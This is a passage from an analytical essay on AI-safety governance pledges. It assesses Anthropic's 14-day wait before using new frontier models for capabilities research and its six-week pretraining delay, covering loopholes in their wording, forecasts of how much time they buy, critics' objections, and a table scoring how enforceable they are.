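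The second is a delay to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Anthropic decided that its next generation of models needed better security and alignment than it had at the time. It therefore delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

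The waiting period is a rule for future models, though it is an experiment that Anthropic can end whenever it likes. The delay is a decision about one model, which Anthropic has not promised to repeat for the next one. Anthropic stopped because its protections weren't ready, which is what the 2023 pledge was meant to make it do. But in 2023 Anthropic at least tried to write the standard down beforehand. This time outsiders learned of the "higher standard" only after Anthropic had applied it, and they can't tell what would satisfy it.

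Amodei wrote that Anthropic hopes to "formalize" its voluntary steps over time, but the passages announcing the two measures contain no mention of who would check compliance and no penalty for breaking them.

METR's team at Anthropic could do the checking, but for the waiting period it would need logs that show which model did which research job. The delay is harder to assess. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one group of models and already planned to spend the following weeks on later stages of training. Another replied that someone would expose the company if it used the announcement as cover for racing ahead. Someone plausibly would expose an outright lie, but employees would have nothing to expose if the delay merely matched the normal schedule. Anthropic could settle the question by showing the evaluators its training schedule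 from before the decision.

The wording of the waiting period leaves several gaps:

- Anthropic judges which models advance the frontier. It could decide that a big improvement on its own last model doesn't count because a rival already has something better.
- The 14 days begin after training, so the promise does not clearly cover research with an unfinished version of the model.
- The promise covers only research that *aims* at capabilities, which leaves out safety research that also improves them.
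- The promise restricts only Anthropic. If it released a model within the 14 days, a rival could use that model for AI research before Anthropic did.

These gaps don't suggest bad faith. Any first draft of such a rule would have similar ones, and finding them is a good reason to run an experiment.

### How much time the measures buy

The total waiting time in a year depends on how many frontier-advancing models Anthropic trains. With two models, it is 28 days (2 × 14), or 8% of the year. With four, it is 56 days (15%), and with six, 84 days (23%).

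The loss of progress is smaller, because researchers still have the previous model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effect with a forecasting model built by AI Futures Project. He assumed the 14-day wait would apply throughout the period in which AI takes over its own development. In the median result, the wait delayed full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

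The pretraining delay had a much smaller effect. In Lifland's median result, it put off dangerous capabilities by two or three days, about 5–7% of the 42 days Anthropic is waiting, because the company's other research continues. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. All of these forecasts are very uncertain, but the reason for the small effect is convincing. A company that delays one stage of training can spend the time improving its methods for that stage.

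Amodei described six weeks as "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because a six-week wait could erase a good part of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI while barely changing when someone builds a dangerous model.

Parekh, citing Reuters, reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors expected the measures to cost much.

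### Whether such a small step is worth having

Olle Häggström thinks the offer is close to worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposed that Anthropic could build six more generations of models before it lost the ability to stop its AI. Even if all progress ceased during each wait, six 14-day waits would gain humanity 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, but he now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50.

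Häggström's main objection is that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days but will not adopt one that long unless rivals have to do the same. Häggström argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever other companies do.

Whether that follows depends on what would happen if Anthropic stopped. As another commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrated, stopping alone is a bad bet if things have roughly an 80% chance of going well with Anthropic in the lead but only 60% with anyone else. Critics can dispute both numbers, and every developer can make the same argument for itself. The argument is also weaker against waiting a bit longer than against stopping. Anthropic could probably move from 14 days to 30 without losing its place at the frontier, and Amodei's reasons for not stopping do not explain why he chose 14.

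Mowshowitz objects to the strategy behind the measures. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts a good practice and competitors copy it. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's idea of the top "woefully inadequate", and argues that by racing to stay ahead, the company encourages others to race towards superintelligence too. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field. He also concedes the race to the top works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, which weakens his case for staying in front.

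The best argument for the 14-day wait is that others can check it and copy it. An evaluator only needs to know when training ended and when the model first did capabilities research, so nobody has to agree on how dangerous the model is. Amodei says competitors do copy safety practices, partly because of recruitment. He asks new employees who joined because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. Lifland wants much longer waits but still calls this one's effect "non-negligible" and sees value in practising. If Congress later requires a 60-day wait, it would help to know how Anthropic decided which models its own wait covered.

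The wait is also fairly credible because it costs Anthropic little. Anthropic can still sell its models during the wait, whereas the running example's gain of $37 million a day, or $518 million over 14 days, assumed that the developer lost sales during a pause. Anthropic would gain only some research time by cheating, so the embarrassment of being caught might be enough to deter it. For the same reason, outsiders would learn little from two years of perfect compliance about whether Anthropic would keep a promise that cost it billions.

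Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appears to have announced a matching waiting period by early December. OpenAI's offer to accept embedded evaluators and its pauses in training this autumn set no rule for its next model. The accord's regular meetings would be an obvious place to propose a common waiting period, but the companies would need antitrust advice before agreeing on one.

### The pledges scored

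| | White House accord | Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic's pretraining delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Six items** | | | |
| Trigger | None | A newly trained model that advances the frontier | Anthropic's view that its protections fell short |
| Activity that stops | None | Using that model for capabilities research | Pretraining one model |
| Who decides | Auditor and board, on controls only | Anthropic | Anthropic |
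| Resumption condition | None | 14 days pass | At least six weeks pass and Anthropic is satisfied |
| Changing the terms | No rule reported | No rule announced | No rule announced |
| Remedy for breach | None | None announced | None announced |
| **Five tests** | | | |
| Can outsiders see a breach? | Partly, if companies name their auditors | Only evaluators who can read the logs | Only evaluators who know the schedule |
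| Can an outsider declare it? | No | No | No |
| Does a breach cost more than it gains? | Probably not | Perhaps, because the gain is small | Unclear |
| Are the terms beyond the developer's power to waive? | No | No | No |
| Does it survive rivals who carry on? | Untested, since nobody has to stop | Yes, so far | Yes, so far |

Anthropic's measures do best on the last test because the company did not make either conditional on what its rivals do, though an unconditional commitment is easier to make for 14 days than for 90.

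Anthropic could improve the waiting period's score without lengthening it. For each new model, it could publish the date training ended and the date the model first did capabilities research, and let METR confirm both. It could also put the waiting period in its Frontier Compliance Framework, so that breaking it would violate California's SB 53 for as long as it stayed in the framework.
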